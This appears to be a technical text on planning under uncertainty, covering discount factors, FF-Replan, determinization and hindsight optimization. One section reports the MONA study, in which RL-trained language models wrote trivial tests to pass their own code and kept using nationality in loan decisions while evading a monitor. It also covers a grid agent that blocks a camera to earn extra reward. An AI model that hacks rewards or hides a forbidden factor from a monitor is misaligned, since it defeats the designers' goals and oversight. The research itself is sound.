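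Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing γ for a particular data set by cross-validation. The designer uses part of the data to plan at several guidance discounts, then scores each policy at γ<sub>eval</sub> in a model estimated from the rest. In their tests, cross-validation came close to the best fixed γ at every data size, while no single γ did well at every size. The method can be biased when data are scarce, because a model estimated from a few samples has too little randomness and may make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

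### A lower discount as a penalty

Statisticians often prevent overfitting by regularization, such as adding a penalty for large parameter values. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) proved in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that, for some learning algorithms, using a lower discount factor is exactly equivalent to adding such a penalty.

Their main example is temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of each state without building a model. After moving from state *s* to *s′* with reward *r*, the algorithm adjusts its estimate *V*(*s*) in proportion to the error *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*). This error can be rewritten as

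$$\frac{\gamma}{\gamma_{\text{eval}}}\left[\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}}{\gamma}r + \gamma_{\text{eval}}V(s') - V(s) - \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{\gamma}V(s)\right].$$

The last term in the brackets pulls the estimate towards zero, as a penalty on *V*(*s*)² would. Learning with the lower discount factor γ therefore gives the same result as learning with γ<sub>eval</sub> and this penalty, if the rewards and step sizes are rescaled. At γ<sub>eval</sub> = 0.99, the penalty's weight is 0.05 for γ = 0.9 and 0.49 for γ = 0.5.

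The penalty applies each time a state appears in the data, so it affects rarely visited states least, although their estimates are the least reliable. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a lower discount to help less when the data cover the states unevenly, and experiments on small grids confirmed this. The lower discount helped more when there were few data and when the process moved slowly between parts of the state space. An ordinary penalty on the parameters worked about as well there.

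They also trained simulated robots on at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored them by undiscounted reward. A γ of about 0.99 worked best at the full 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with fewer steps, though the results varied widely between tasks. The equivalence proof covers temporal-difference learning, not planning with an estimated model, so it adds to the theorem about possible policies but doesn't replace it.

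### Other ways to limit overfitting

Discounting is one way to restrict the policies a planner considers. Arumugam and colleagues proved a general version of the two-term bound for any restricted set of policies. The loss is at most the value lost by excluding the best policy, plus twice the largest difference between a remaining policy's value in the estimated model and its value in the true one. A larger set reduces the first term but increases the chance that one of its policies has a much higher value in the estimated model than in the true one.

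Arumugam and colleagues first tried making the planner assume that, with probability ε, a random action would replace the one it chose. This makes plans that depend on a long series of exact moves look less attractive. On random MDPs like those above, an intermediate ε gave the lowest loss, and the best ε fell as the data increased. The discount factor had shown almost the same pattern in reverse. They suspect that random actions also shorten the effective planning horizon, because they make distant states harder to predict. Their formulas support this, since the bound on the loss from restricting the planner this way is almost the same as the bound for a guidance discount of γ<sub>eval</sub>(1 − ε).

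Another remedy limits the size of the neural network that represents the policy. In Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land gently, Arumugam and colleagues learned a model from 40,000 episodes and used it to train policy networks with 1 to 2,000 hidden units. Larger networks kept doing better in the learned model, but beyond about 250 units they did worse in the actual simulation. This remedy leaves the horizon unchanged, so it may be more suitable when rewards come late.

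### Problem structure and hidden information

The best guidance discount also depends on the problem. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* derives a bound in which the loss from a shorter horizon and the loss from using an estimated model both depend on how much actions change the probabilities of the next state and how much the optimal value differs between states. The bound also uses the Blackwell discount factor, above which the optimal policy stops changing. Planning with a discount factor above that value can still increase the loss from errors in an estimated model.

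The paper then covers agents that can't distinguish all the states. In 10,000 random MDPs with 10 states each, the states were merged into between 1 and 10 groups, and the agent saw only its current group. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the number of groups fell. With a single group, the agent's actions can't affect what it sees next, so γ = 0 is enough.

In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the highest discount tested, 0.98, worked best with accurate sensors. With moderate sensor noise, some lower discounts did better than 0.98. With strong noise, the agents failed to learn the task at any discount.

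A short horizon works much less well when the agent can reduce its uncertainty by collecting information. The policies in the tests with merged states saw only the current group, so they couldn't combine observations over time. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) tests tasks that require several observations before a decision. At γ = 0.99, a planner that scores both information and reward succeeded more often than one that scores only reward, by 7 percentage points on a diagnosis task and 22 on a bandit task, where the agent must find out which option gives the most reward. At γ = 0.9, the two planners behaved identically because the discount made the benefit of further observations too small.

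Limited data don't always favour a lower discount factor. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) trained agents on a fixed data set for long tasks with rare rewards. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999 improved every agent tested. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, a low discount factor removes most of the signal along with the noise.

### When the reward is wrong

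More data can correct a model but not a reward that leaves out part of what the designer wants. An agent given such a reward may turn to reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way the designer would reject. Some hacks take several steps, each useless without the others. A planner that ignores later rewards has no reason to prepare such a hack, but it also has no reason to prepare useful work whose reward comes later.

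Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this by separating the agent's horizon from the overseer's. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In each state *s*, training favours the action *a* with the highest

$$r(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where *r* is the immediate reward and *r<sup>A</sup>* is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person or another AI model. Rewards from later steps don't count towards the choice, so the agent in effect plans with γ = 0.

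Approval works like a tail value that comes from the overseer's judgement instead of the agent's own search. Perfect approval, like any exact tail value, would make the agent optimal for the given reward. If the approval equalled the value of following an expert's policy, the agent would do at least as well as the expert. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer into approving its current action, but not to arrange higher rewards for its later actions.

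Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which also credits the tests with the reward for the code, taught the model to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, the model repeated one test that used an already sorted list and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less of the reward used in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

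In the second environment, a language model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized references to nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, nationality still influenced the decisions, although the monitor detected almost nothing. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its performance.

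The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 per box, minus a small penalty per step, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The designer's objective gives 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. Ignoring the step penalties, this hack raises the agent's reward from 1 to 2 and lowers the designer's score from 1 to 0.

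In Camera Dropbox, the best horizon also depends on how accurate the approval is. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task as intended, and longer horizons made blocking the camera more common. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without any hacking.

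### What MONA gives up

If the reward is accurate, ignoring later rewards can only reduce performance unless the overseer's approval is good enough to replace them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took the move for a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The restriction prevents good strategies as well as hacks when the overseer doesn't understand them. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks people could usually still detect and correct.

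MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming environment, the model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer, without any setup in earlier steps. The designer therefore has to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

The approval must not depend on what the action actually leads to. In one version of the loan test, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. Nationality then influenced the decisions again, even though the agent was still trained one step at a time. An overseer who waited for the final reward and passed it back as approval would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

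In Camera Dropbox, the accurate approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, but a practical overseer would have to learn what to approve. Heath (2026) compared the two cases in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the data released with the original experiments, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained with MONA and accurate approval hacked the reward in 0% of cases and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then trained simple classifiers to recognize intended behaviour and hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases.

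This doesn't establish that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it. Heath's agents also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might make the agents more capable or bring the hacking back.

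## FF-Replan and planning on a determinized model

A planner that determinizes replaces its probabilistic model with one in which every action has a single certain outcome, so it ignores probabilities when it predicts what will happen. It then only has to find a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal, which is a classical planning problem. Programs for classical planning are very fast, whereas programs that reason about chance can often handle only small problems.

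FF-Replan won the first international competition for probabilistic planners in 2004, which made this method well known. In *FF-Replan*, Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) called the result surprising for such a simple program and hoped their description would help others beat it.

### Plan, act, replan

The "FF" in the name is a classical planner by Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel. FF-Replan uses it as follows:

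1. Before the first move, it converts the probabilistic model into a deterministic one.
2. It gives FF the current state and the goal, and FF returns a sequence of actions.
3. It simulates this sequence in the deterministic model and stores each state on the way, together with the action planned for it.
4. It carries out the planned action in the real environment and observes the new state. If that state is in the store, it takes the stored action. If not, it returns to step 2.

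The deterministic model stays the same each time the planner replans, so an unexpected outcome changes only the state from which the next plan starts. For example, a robot that has just dropped a block makes its next plan using a model in which it cannot drop blocks.

This does little harm in blocksworld, a standard test problem in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. In the competition's version, each attempt to pick up or put down a block had a 0.25 probability of dropping it onto the table. FF-Replan plans as if drops never happen and makes a new plan after each one. A drop adds a few moves, and a planner that modeled the drops would act in much the same way.

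FF-Replan also simplifies some goals. If the task is to put any green block on any blue block, it picks two particular blocks at the start and ignores the others. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen pair can be much harder to stack than another, or even impossible.

### The likeliest outcome or the most convenient one

In most of the competition's problems, the designer's objective is essentially to maximize the probability of reaching the goal. FF-Replan instead looks for a short plan in the deterministic model, which has two versions.

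Single-outcome determinization keeps the likeliest outcome of each action and deletes the rest. If *f*(*s*, *a*) is the likeliest next state, the surrogate value of an action is

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = -1 + \tilde V(f(s,a)),$$

where *Ṽ*(*s*) is minus the number of actions in the shortest plan from *s*, or minus infinity if there is no plan. All-outcomes determinization turns every possible outcome into a separate action with that outcome for certain. The planner can then pick whichever outcome suits it, and the surrogate value becomes

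$$\tilde Q(s,a) = -1 + \max_{s':\,P(s' \mid s,a)>0} \tilde V(s').$$

This planner takes the best of the possible next states, however unlikely, whereas an expected-utility planner would average over them. FF tends to find short plans but doesn't guarantee the shortest, so FF-Replan maximizes either surrogate only approximately.

The single-outcome version can make an easy problem look impossible. In Zeno travel, one of the competition's problems, an aeroplane carries people between cities. Boarding takes a random amount of time, modelled as an action that succeeds with probability 1/20 and otherwise changes nothing. The most likely outcome is that nothing happens, so in the deterministic model nobody ever boards and FF finds no plan, even though repeating the action is enough in the original problem.

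The all-outcomes version has no trouble with boarding, but its plans may rely on accidents. Moving a block to the table normally takes two actions, picking it up and putting it down. A failed pick-up also leaves the block on the table, so the planner can move it in one action by assuming the pick-up will fail. Yoon and colleagues suspect that such shortcuts explain why FF sometimes found plans faster with all outcomes available. Plans that rely on them are less accurate, though, because only one in four pick-ups fails.

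If a problem has finitely many states and no dead ends, and the all-outcomes version always finds a shortest plan, it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. In every state, the planned outcome has some chance of occurring, and when it does, the remaining plan is one step shorter. Sooner or later, enough planned outcomes occur in a row to reach the goal.

The all-outcomes planner can take a long time to reach its goal. Suppose a stuck door opens with probability 0.01 at each push, and a detour around it takes two steps that always work. The planner counts one step for the door and two for the detour, so it pushes the door. After each failure it replans and pushes again, so it needs 100 pushes on average.

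### The climber

When a problem has dead ends, the planner may not get another attempt. Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, illustrated this with a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Climbing down without it takes one step but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. Calling for help always gets the ladder put back, and the person then climbs down safely in a second step.

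The best policy is to call for help, which succeeds with probability 1, compared with 0.6 for climbing down alone. Both versions of FF-Replan climb down alone because that plan takes one step instead of two and neither version accounts for the risk of falling. The single-outcome model leaves out the fall because it is the less likely outcome. The all-outcomes model includes the fall, but as a separate action that the planner can leave out of its plan. The planning loss is 0.4 in both cases.

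The two versions choose differently once the chance of a fall exceeds 50%. The single-outcome model then treats the fall as certain, so its planner calls for help, while the all-outcomes planner would still climb down even with a 99% chance of death.

### Charging for unlikely outcomes

Little and Thiebaux also considered an all-outcomes model in which an outcome with probability *p* costs −log *p* instead of one step. With natural logarithms, climbing down safely without the ladder costs −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51. Calling for help and using the ladder costs nothing because both steps are certain, so the planner now correctly chooses to call for help.

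These costs have a clear meaning. Adding up −log *p* along a path gives minus the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so the cheapest path is the one most likely to unfold exactly as planned. The designer, however, cares about the total probability of all the paths that reach the goal. If *W*(*s*) is 1 at the goal and 0 at a dead end, the two calculations are

$$\text{planner: } W(s) = \max_a \max_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,W(s'), \qquad \text{designer: } W(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,W(s').$$

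The planner's figure is never too high, but it can be much too low for an action with several good outcomes.

Suppose action A leads to the goal with probability 0.4 and otherwise to a dead end. Action B has three good outcomes, each with probability 0.3 and each leading to the goal by a different safe route, and a 0.1 chance of a dead end. The most likely path to the goal has a negative log probability of −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92 through A and −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 through B. The planner minimizes this value, so it picks A and succeeds 40% of the time, whereas B would have succeeded 90% of the time.

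The choice even depends on irrelevant details of the model. If the modeller described B's three good outcomes as a single outcome with probability 0.9, B would cost only 0.11 and the planner would pick it.

Actions that can be repeated cause the same problem. Suppose each of the climber's calls has a 0.5 chance of being heard, and the climber can keep calling. Calling then succeeds eventually with probability 1. But the most likely single path, on which the first call works, has probability 0.5 and a negative log probability of 0.69. The planner climbs because the figure for climbing is lower, at 0.51. Climbing would be the right choice only if there were time for one attempt at either action.

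Pineda and Zilberstein mention HMDPP, a planner that handles repetition better by using a "self-loop" determinization. It treats every unplanned outcome as leaving the state unchanged, so it counts an outcome with probability *p* as 1/*p* steps, the average number of attempts needed. The stuck door then correctly counts as 100 steps and the detour as 2. But in the original climber problem, climbing counts as 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 steps and calling for help as 2, so a planner using only these step counts would still send the climber down without a ladder. HMDPP therefore adds a separate estimate that steers it away from dead ends.

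### The 2004 competition

The organizers describe the competition in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005). Seven groups entered ten planners. For each of 20 problems, a planner had 15 minutes to complete 30 runs.

The single-outcome version of FF-Replan won the overall ranking, mainly because of its results on blocksworld and boxworld, which made up 14 of the 20 problems. Boxworld is a delivery problem in which a truck takes a wrong turn with probability 0.2 and can always drive back. FF-Replan completed all 30 runs on 12 of these 14 problems. The all-outcomes version, which Yoon and colleagues tested after the competition, completed all 30 runs on all 14.

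The other problems gave a different picture:

| Problem | Single-outcome version, successes in 30 runs | All-outcomes version, successes in 30 runs | Expected successes of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding blocksworld | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Tireworld without roadside help | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Towers of Hanoise | 0 | 11 | 19 |
| Fileworld | 14 | 29 | 30 |
| Zeno travel | 0 | 30 | 30 |

In exploding blocksworld, each block carries a charge that may go off, with probability 0.3, when the arm puts the block down. The explosion destroys whatever is underneath, and the block is harmless afterwards. The usual method is to spread all the blocks on the table first, but putting down seven of them destroys the table 92% of the time. A careful planner first sets off a block's charge by repeatedly putting the block down on another one it doesn't need. The competition problem had too few spare blocks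 within reach for this to work every time, so even the best policy succeeds only 49% of the time.

FF-Replan has no reason to take such precautions, because its single-outcome model contains no explosions. It still did better than the other entrants, none of which completed a run. Most of the other entrants in the main ranking didn't attempt the problem.

In tireworld, a car gets a flat tyre with probability 0.15 on each move and needs a spare to continue. The shortest route takes nine moves and has no spares, so a car taking it arrives with probability 0.85⁹ ≈ 0.23, which matches FF-Replan's 7 successes in 30 runs. A longer route passes several spares, and the best policy arrives about 57% of the time. The planner mGPT came close, with 16 successes. A planner from the University of Massachusetts is recorded as succeeding in all 30 runs, but a bug in the competition server had let it take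 actions that should have been unavailable.

Towers of Hanoise is a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in which the player can move one or two disks at a time and may lose them permanently. Until the largest disk has moved, moving two disks is much riskier than moving one, but after that it is better because it takes fewer moves. Switching from one disk to two at that point succeeds 62% of the time, and always moving two succeeds 37% of the time. The all-outcomes version of FF-Replan succeeded in 11 of 30 runs, also 37%, as expected from a planner that counts only steps.

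Fileworld has no dead ends, and the time limit probably explains the missing successes there. The planner must sort 30 files into five folders, and it learns which folder a file belongs in only by checking. Each folder is equally likely. The all-outcomes version can assume that every file belongs in the same folder, so most checks force it to plan again. Its 29 successful runs averaged 29 seconds and the single-outcome version's 14 averaged 60, so each version's successes used most of its 15 minutes.

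### The 2006 competition

Yoon and colleagues did not enter FF-Replan in the next competition but ran it on its 135 problems, 15 from each of nine domains. The all-outcomes version had the highest success rate in five domains and the second highest in the other four. Averaged over the domains, it succeeded in 77% of runs, compared with 54% for the official winner, FPG, which learns a policy by gradient methods. The single-outcome version averaged 41% and failed every run in three domains.

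| Domain | Success rate: FF-Replan (all-outcomes), FPG | Average actions in successful runs: FF-Replan (all-outcomes), FPG |
|---|---|---|
| Pitchcatch | 54%, 23% | 588, 20 |
| Zeno travel | 100%, 27% | 246, 45 |
| Exploding blocksworld | 52%, 43% | 19, 4 |
| Tireworld | 82%, 75% | 2.7, 2.7 |
| Schedule | 51%, 54% | 105, 198 |
| Random | 100%, 65% | 20, 103 |

In the pitchcatch domain, where the planner has to catch certain types of ball, FF-Replan needed 588 actions on average, compared with 20 for FPG. These averages cover only successful runs, and FF-Replan succeeded more than twice as often, so it may have solved harder problems that FPG did not. Yoon and colleagues still consider FF-Replan's plans in pitchcatch and Zeno travel far from optimal. In two other domains, FPG needed many more actions than FF-Replan.

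### Why such a crude method won

Yoon and colleagues attribute FF-Replan's success to the speed of classical planners and to test problems where ignoring probabilities seldom hurt its performance. Many planners that accounted for probabilities failed because the problems were too large for them, so a quick plan based on an inaccurate model often did better than no plan.

Even problems with dead ends could often be solved without careful planning. The 2006 version of exploding blocksworld was much easier than the 2004 version because explosions mattered less. FF-Replan's 82% in tireworld is less impressive than it looks, because many of the problems did not require a careful choice of route, and on some of those that did, FF-Replan seems to have succeeded by luck.

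Younes and colleagues similarly concluded from the 2004 results that adding random failures to a classical problem does not make it a good test of planning under uncertainty, because a planner can try again. Yoon and colleagues suggested running a replanner while designing future test problems and keeping those on which it does badly.

### Probabilistically interesting problems

Little and Thiebaux worked out the conditions such a test problem must meet, and they call a problem that meets them probabilistically interesting. The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* restates these conditions informally.

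There must be more than one path to the goal, and the planner's choice of action must affect which one it follows. If chance alone determines which path it follows, knowing the probabilities doesn't help. There must also be a dead end that the planner can avoid or make less likely through its choice of action. Ordinary blocksworld fails this condition because the arm can always pick up a dropped block.

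Finally, avoiding the dead end must not be trivial. A classical planner won't use an action that always leads to a dead end, because no plan can reach the goal from there. The difficult case is a choice like the climber's, where one action may lead to either the goal or a dead end and another may also reach the goal, but with less risk.

In such problems, determinization removes the information needed to choose between the actions. Some determinized planners still choose correctly, as the one with −log *p* costs does for the climber, but only because their simplification happens to suit the problem.

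Little and Thiebaux's best-known test problem is triangle tireworld, which Trevizan and Veloso also used to test their short-sighted planners. The start and goal are at two corners of a triangle of roads. The direct route along one side has no spare tyres, while the longer route through the third corner has one at every stop. Larger versions add stops to the direct route, and each added stop reduces the chance of reaching the goal that way.

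Both versions of FF-Replan choose the direct route because it is shorter. Using −log *p* as the cost of each outcome doesn't change that choice. Suppose each move causes a flat with probability 0.5, the direct route has three stops, and the long route has seven. On the direct route, the car gets past all three stops without a flat with probability 1/8 and is stranded with probability 7/8. On the long route, the car always arrives, but each of the 128 possible patterns of flats has a probability of only 1/128. The planner compares the most likely single path on each route, 1/8 against 1/128, and so chooses the direct route.

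### When the worst case is the right assumption

Pineda and Zilberstein tried two single-outcome models of triangle tireworld, with 50 attempts at each of ten problems of increasing size. In one model, the car never gets a flat tire. The planner using this model reached the goal 30, 10 and 4 times on the three smallest problems and never on the others.

In the other model, the car gets a flat on every move. A route without spares is then impossible, so the planner takes the longer route. It reached the goal in all 50 attempts at each of the first nine problems and in 28 attempts at the largest, where it ran out of time. The prediction of a flat is wrong about half the time in a typical version of the problem, but the planner still ranks the routes correctly.

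Assuming the worst is not a good general rule. Pineda and Zilberstein also tested determinization on racetrack, in which a car must reach the finish line in as few moves as possible. When the driver changes speed, the car sometimes slips and keeps its old speed, or the change differs from the intended one in one direction. They tried every way of keeping one outcome per type of action, and every way of keeping two, and compared the best of each with the optimal policy:

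| Track | States | Extra cost, best single outcome | Extra cost, best two outcomes | Extra cost, all-outcomes version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 239 | 9% | 5% | 127% |
| Medium | 2,219 | 28% | 7% | 119% |
| Large | 24,587 | 49% | 12% | 103% |

The two-outcome planner keeps some of the randomness in its model and adjusts the probabilities of the two outcomes to add up to 1. On the largest track, this reduced the extra cost by about three quarters.

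The all-outcomes version took more than twice as many moves as the optimal policy on every track. Even when the driver does not accelerate, the car has a small chance of changing speed in any given direction. An all-outcomes planner can therefore choose never to accelerate and plan for these errors to steer the car to the finish.

The racetrack results also show a limit of Little and Thiebaux's conditions, which concern the chance of reaching the goal. Pineda and Zilberstein's method assumes that some policy can always reach the goal, so the losses on the racetrack come from extra moves instead of dead ends. A designer who cares about the number of moves needs to check more than whether a problem is probabilistically interesting.

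### Preparing for surprises

FF-Replan handles an unexpected outcome only after it occurs, but several later planners account for such outcomes in advance. For example, FF-Hindsight makes plans for many sampled futures and averages their values, while RFF prepares for likely deviations from a plan before executing it.

RFF, by Florent Teichteil-Königsbuch, Ugur Kuter and Guillaume Infantes, starts with a plan from FF. It then finds states outside the plan that an unexpected outcome could lead to, calls FF from those states, and adds the new plans to its policy. It repeats this until the probability of reaching an uncovered state is below a threshold set by the designer. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, at least 90% of runs should stay within the covered states. RFF won the 2008 competition. Each of its plans still comes from a deterministic model, so covering more states doesn't guarantee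 the best actions in them.

Pineda and Zilberstein instead divide each action's outcomes into primary outcomes, which the model allows any number of times, and exceptions, which it allows at most *k* times. The planner's state becomes a pair (*s*, *j*), where *j* is the number of exceptions still allowed. While *j* is above zero, the planner uses the true probabilities, and each exception reduces *j* by one. When *j* reaches zero, only primary outcomes remain, with their probabilities adjusted to add up to 1.

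With *k* = 0 and one primary outcome per action, this is ordinary single-outcome determinization. Setting *k* = 1 is enough to solve the climber problem, because the planner's model then includes the 40% chance of a fall. In triangle tireworld, the model can treat a flat tyre as an exception and still include the first flat, which would strand the car on the direct route but not on the long one.

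A model that allows at most *k* exceptions can miss dangers that require more than *k*. Suppose a boat has two engines and needs only one to get home. With *k* = 1, the planner accounts for the failure of either engine but not both, so its plan does not include bringing a radio. If one engine fails at sea, the planner replans to allow for another failure, but the radio is on shore. The horizon effect in chess is similar, but the limit is on the number of moves rather than exceptions.

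Raising *k* gives the planner more states to consider. In principle, the model has *k* + 1 copies of every state, but ruling out further exceptions can make most of these copies unreachable. Where *j* is zero and each action has one primary outcome, the remaining problem is deterministic. Pineda and Zilberstein's algorithm FF-LAO\* uses FF to solve that part and a probabilistic search for the rest. If the reduced model has a policy certain to reach the goal, and the initial cost estimates are never too high, the algorithm finds such a policy. This guarantee holds only in the reduced model, so an execution with more than *k* exceptions can still fail to reach the goal.

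During execution, the planner replans once it has used up its *k* exceptions. Because this rule is fixed, Pineda and Zilberstein could calculate the expected cost of the resulting behaviour in the true model, including the replanning. When a problem is small enough for this calculation, a designer can compare reduced models directly instead of guessing which outcomes matter. In their experiments, allowing several primary outcomes and planning for a few exceptions could each improve on standard determinization. But they found no simple rule for choosing the primary outcomes, because choosing the most likely outcome failed in triangle tireworld and choosing the worst would do badly on the racetrack.

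### After the early competitions

Later competitions included more probabilistically interesting problems, and determinizing planners stopped dominating them. From 2011, the organizers also used a new modelling language, RDDL, which makes it easier to describe many random events that happen at once. Such problems are awkward for all-outcomes determinization, which turns each possible outcome of an action into a separate action. If each of 20 machines may or may not break down during a step, every action has 2²⁰ (about a million) possible outcomes.

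PROST, a planner based on the tree search method UCT, won the International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2011 and 2014 and came second in 2018. It samples outcomes according to their probabilities, so a likely disaster lowers the average value of a risky action. PROST still uses determinization for its first estimates of each action's value, which it gets from a quick search in a deterministic model. Further simulations can correct those estimates if they are too optimistic, whereas FF-Replan has no way to correct its own.

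The 2023 competition included problems with both discrete and continuous quantities. Its winner, DiSProD, approximates the probability distribution over future states and adjusts its actions to improve the expected result. Researchers have also extended replanning to such problems. Some convert a determinized model into a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Others improve a whole sequence of actions by gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks.

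Schmalz, in *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees*, still counts replanners among the most efficient ways to find a usable solution quickly and improve it as time allows. But existing replanners don't guarantee an optimal solution or that they will reach the goal, even when some policy always would. Schmalz's replanner, CoGNeRe, uses techniques from operations research to provide such guarantees.

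## Averaging plans made for known futures

FF-Replan plans for a single future, either the most likely one or the most convenient one. A planner can instead sample many futures according to their probabilities, make a separate plan for each, and average the results. This method, called hindsight optimization, began in scheduling and network management. Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008) applied it to problems in which an agent must reach a goal, in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*.

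A sampled future fixes in advance what each action would lead to in each state at each step. This makes the problem deterministic, so a classical planner can look for the best plan that starts with a given action. The action's score is the average result of these plans over the sampled futures. The agent takes the action with the highest score, observes the new state, and starts again with fresh futures. With 10 actions and 30 futures, this requires 300 plans before every move. Later versions reduced this work by skipping actions that were unlikely to help and by reusing earlier plans.

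### Three values in order

Let *R*(π, *F*) be the return of policy π in future *F*, and *R*(*p*, *F*) the return of a fixed sequence of actions *p*. The literal planner, the hindsight planner and the all-outcomes planner then maximize three different quantities:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{true value:}\quad & \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_F\,[R(\pi,F)] \\
\text{hindsight value:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_F\,[\max_p R(p,F)] \\
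\text{all-outcomes value:}\quad & \max_F\, \max_p R(p,F)
\end{aligned}$$

The first is the value of the best policy for the average future, the second is the average value of the best plans, and the third is the value of the best plan in the best future.

The hindsight value is at least as large as the true value. In any particular future, a policy produces some sequence of actions, and the best sequence for that future does at least as well. Since this holds in every future, it also holds on average. The all-outcomes value is at least as large as the hindsight value, because an average never exceeds the largest of the numbers averaged. The same reasoning applies to the score of a single action if every plan and policy must start with that action.

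Scoring an action by its average over futures, instead of by its best future, corrects several of FF-Replan's mistakes. For the climber on the roof, climbing down alone scores 0.6 because it succeeds in 60% of futures, and calling for help scores 1 because it succeeds in all of them. An action with three good outcomes, each with probability 0.3, correctly scores 0.9. In triangle tireworld, the first move along the direct route strands the car in half of all futures, so it can't score more than 0.5, while the long route scores 1.

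Yoon and colleagues found that their planner did better than FF-Replan and several other probabilistic planners on many problems. But each of its plans relies on facts that the agent will not know when it acts, and more samples cannot remove this weakness.

### Two doors and a clue

An agent stands at the entrance to a room with two doors. A prize of 10 is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent can take 7 and leave, or walk in and open one door. It can also pay 1 at the entrance to learn which door hides the prize, then walk in and open that door.

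| First move | True value | Hindsight value | All-outcomes value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 7 and leave | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Walk in and guess | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Pay 1 for the clue | 9 | 9 | 9 |

In each sampled future the prize has a known location, so the plan for that future goes straight to it. About half the plans open the left door and half open the right one, and all of them earn 10. But the agent can't tell the two kinds of future apart, so it has to use the same rule in both. The hindsight planner opens a door without paying for the clue and earns 5 on average, a planning loss of 4.

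Once the agent is inside, the planner correctly scores each door at 5, because opening the left door now earns nothing in futures where the prize is on the right. The overestimate affects only choices that come after the first move.

If the clue were also on sale inside the room, the planner would buy it, since 9 is more than 5. But it would just as readily pay 1 for a blank sheet of paper, because either purchase postpones the choice of door, and the planner assumes it will choose correctly later.

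The same holds for any clue. In a sampled future, the plan already fits everything the clue could reveal, so learning it changes neither the plan nor the return. Replacing the clue with a blank sheet at the same price would leave every term in the average unchanged. The planner therefore counts the cost and physical effects of an information-gathering action but assigns no value to the information. *Lifting Model Sampling for General Game Playing*, a paper on programs that can play any game given a description of its rules, criticizes sampling methods because "they value information at zero".

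### Why independent futures matter

The way the planner samples futures can change its choice. In the example, a single draw places the prize, so exactly one door is empty in each future. A modeller could instead treat opening a door as an action that yields 10 with probability 1/2, with a separate draw for each door. Both doors are then empty in a quarter of the futures, so walking in scores 7.5 instead of 10. The clue still scores 9 if the door it names always holds the prize in the model, so the planner buys it. The true values are the same in both models because the agent opens only one door.

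Yoon and colleagues investigated when success can be guaranteed. Suppose the planner independently draws a separate outcome for every combination of state, action and step, and there are finitely many of each. The hindsight probability of reaching the goal within *T* steps is then 1 exactly when some policy is certain to reach it within *T* steps.

If such a policy exists, it supplies a successful plan in every future. If none exists, every available action has at least one outcome that leaves success uncertain. When outcomes are drawn independently, there is some chance that a future contains such an outcome for every action, at every state and step where the agent could need that action. No plan works in that future, so the hindsight probability is below 1.

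If the averages are exact and the horizon counts down to a fixed deadline, the planner therefore reaches the goal whenever some policy is certain to reach it. A limited sample weakens this guarantee. If an action leads to a dead end with probability 0.01, there is a 74% chance that the dead end appears in none of 30 sampled futures.

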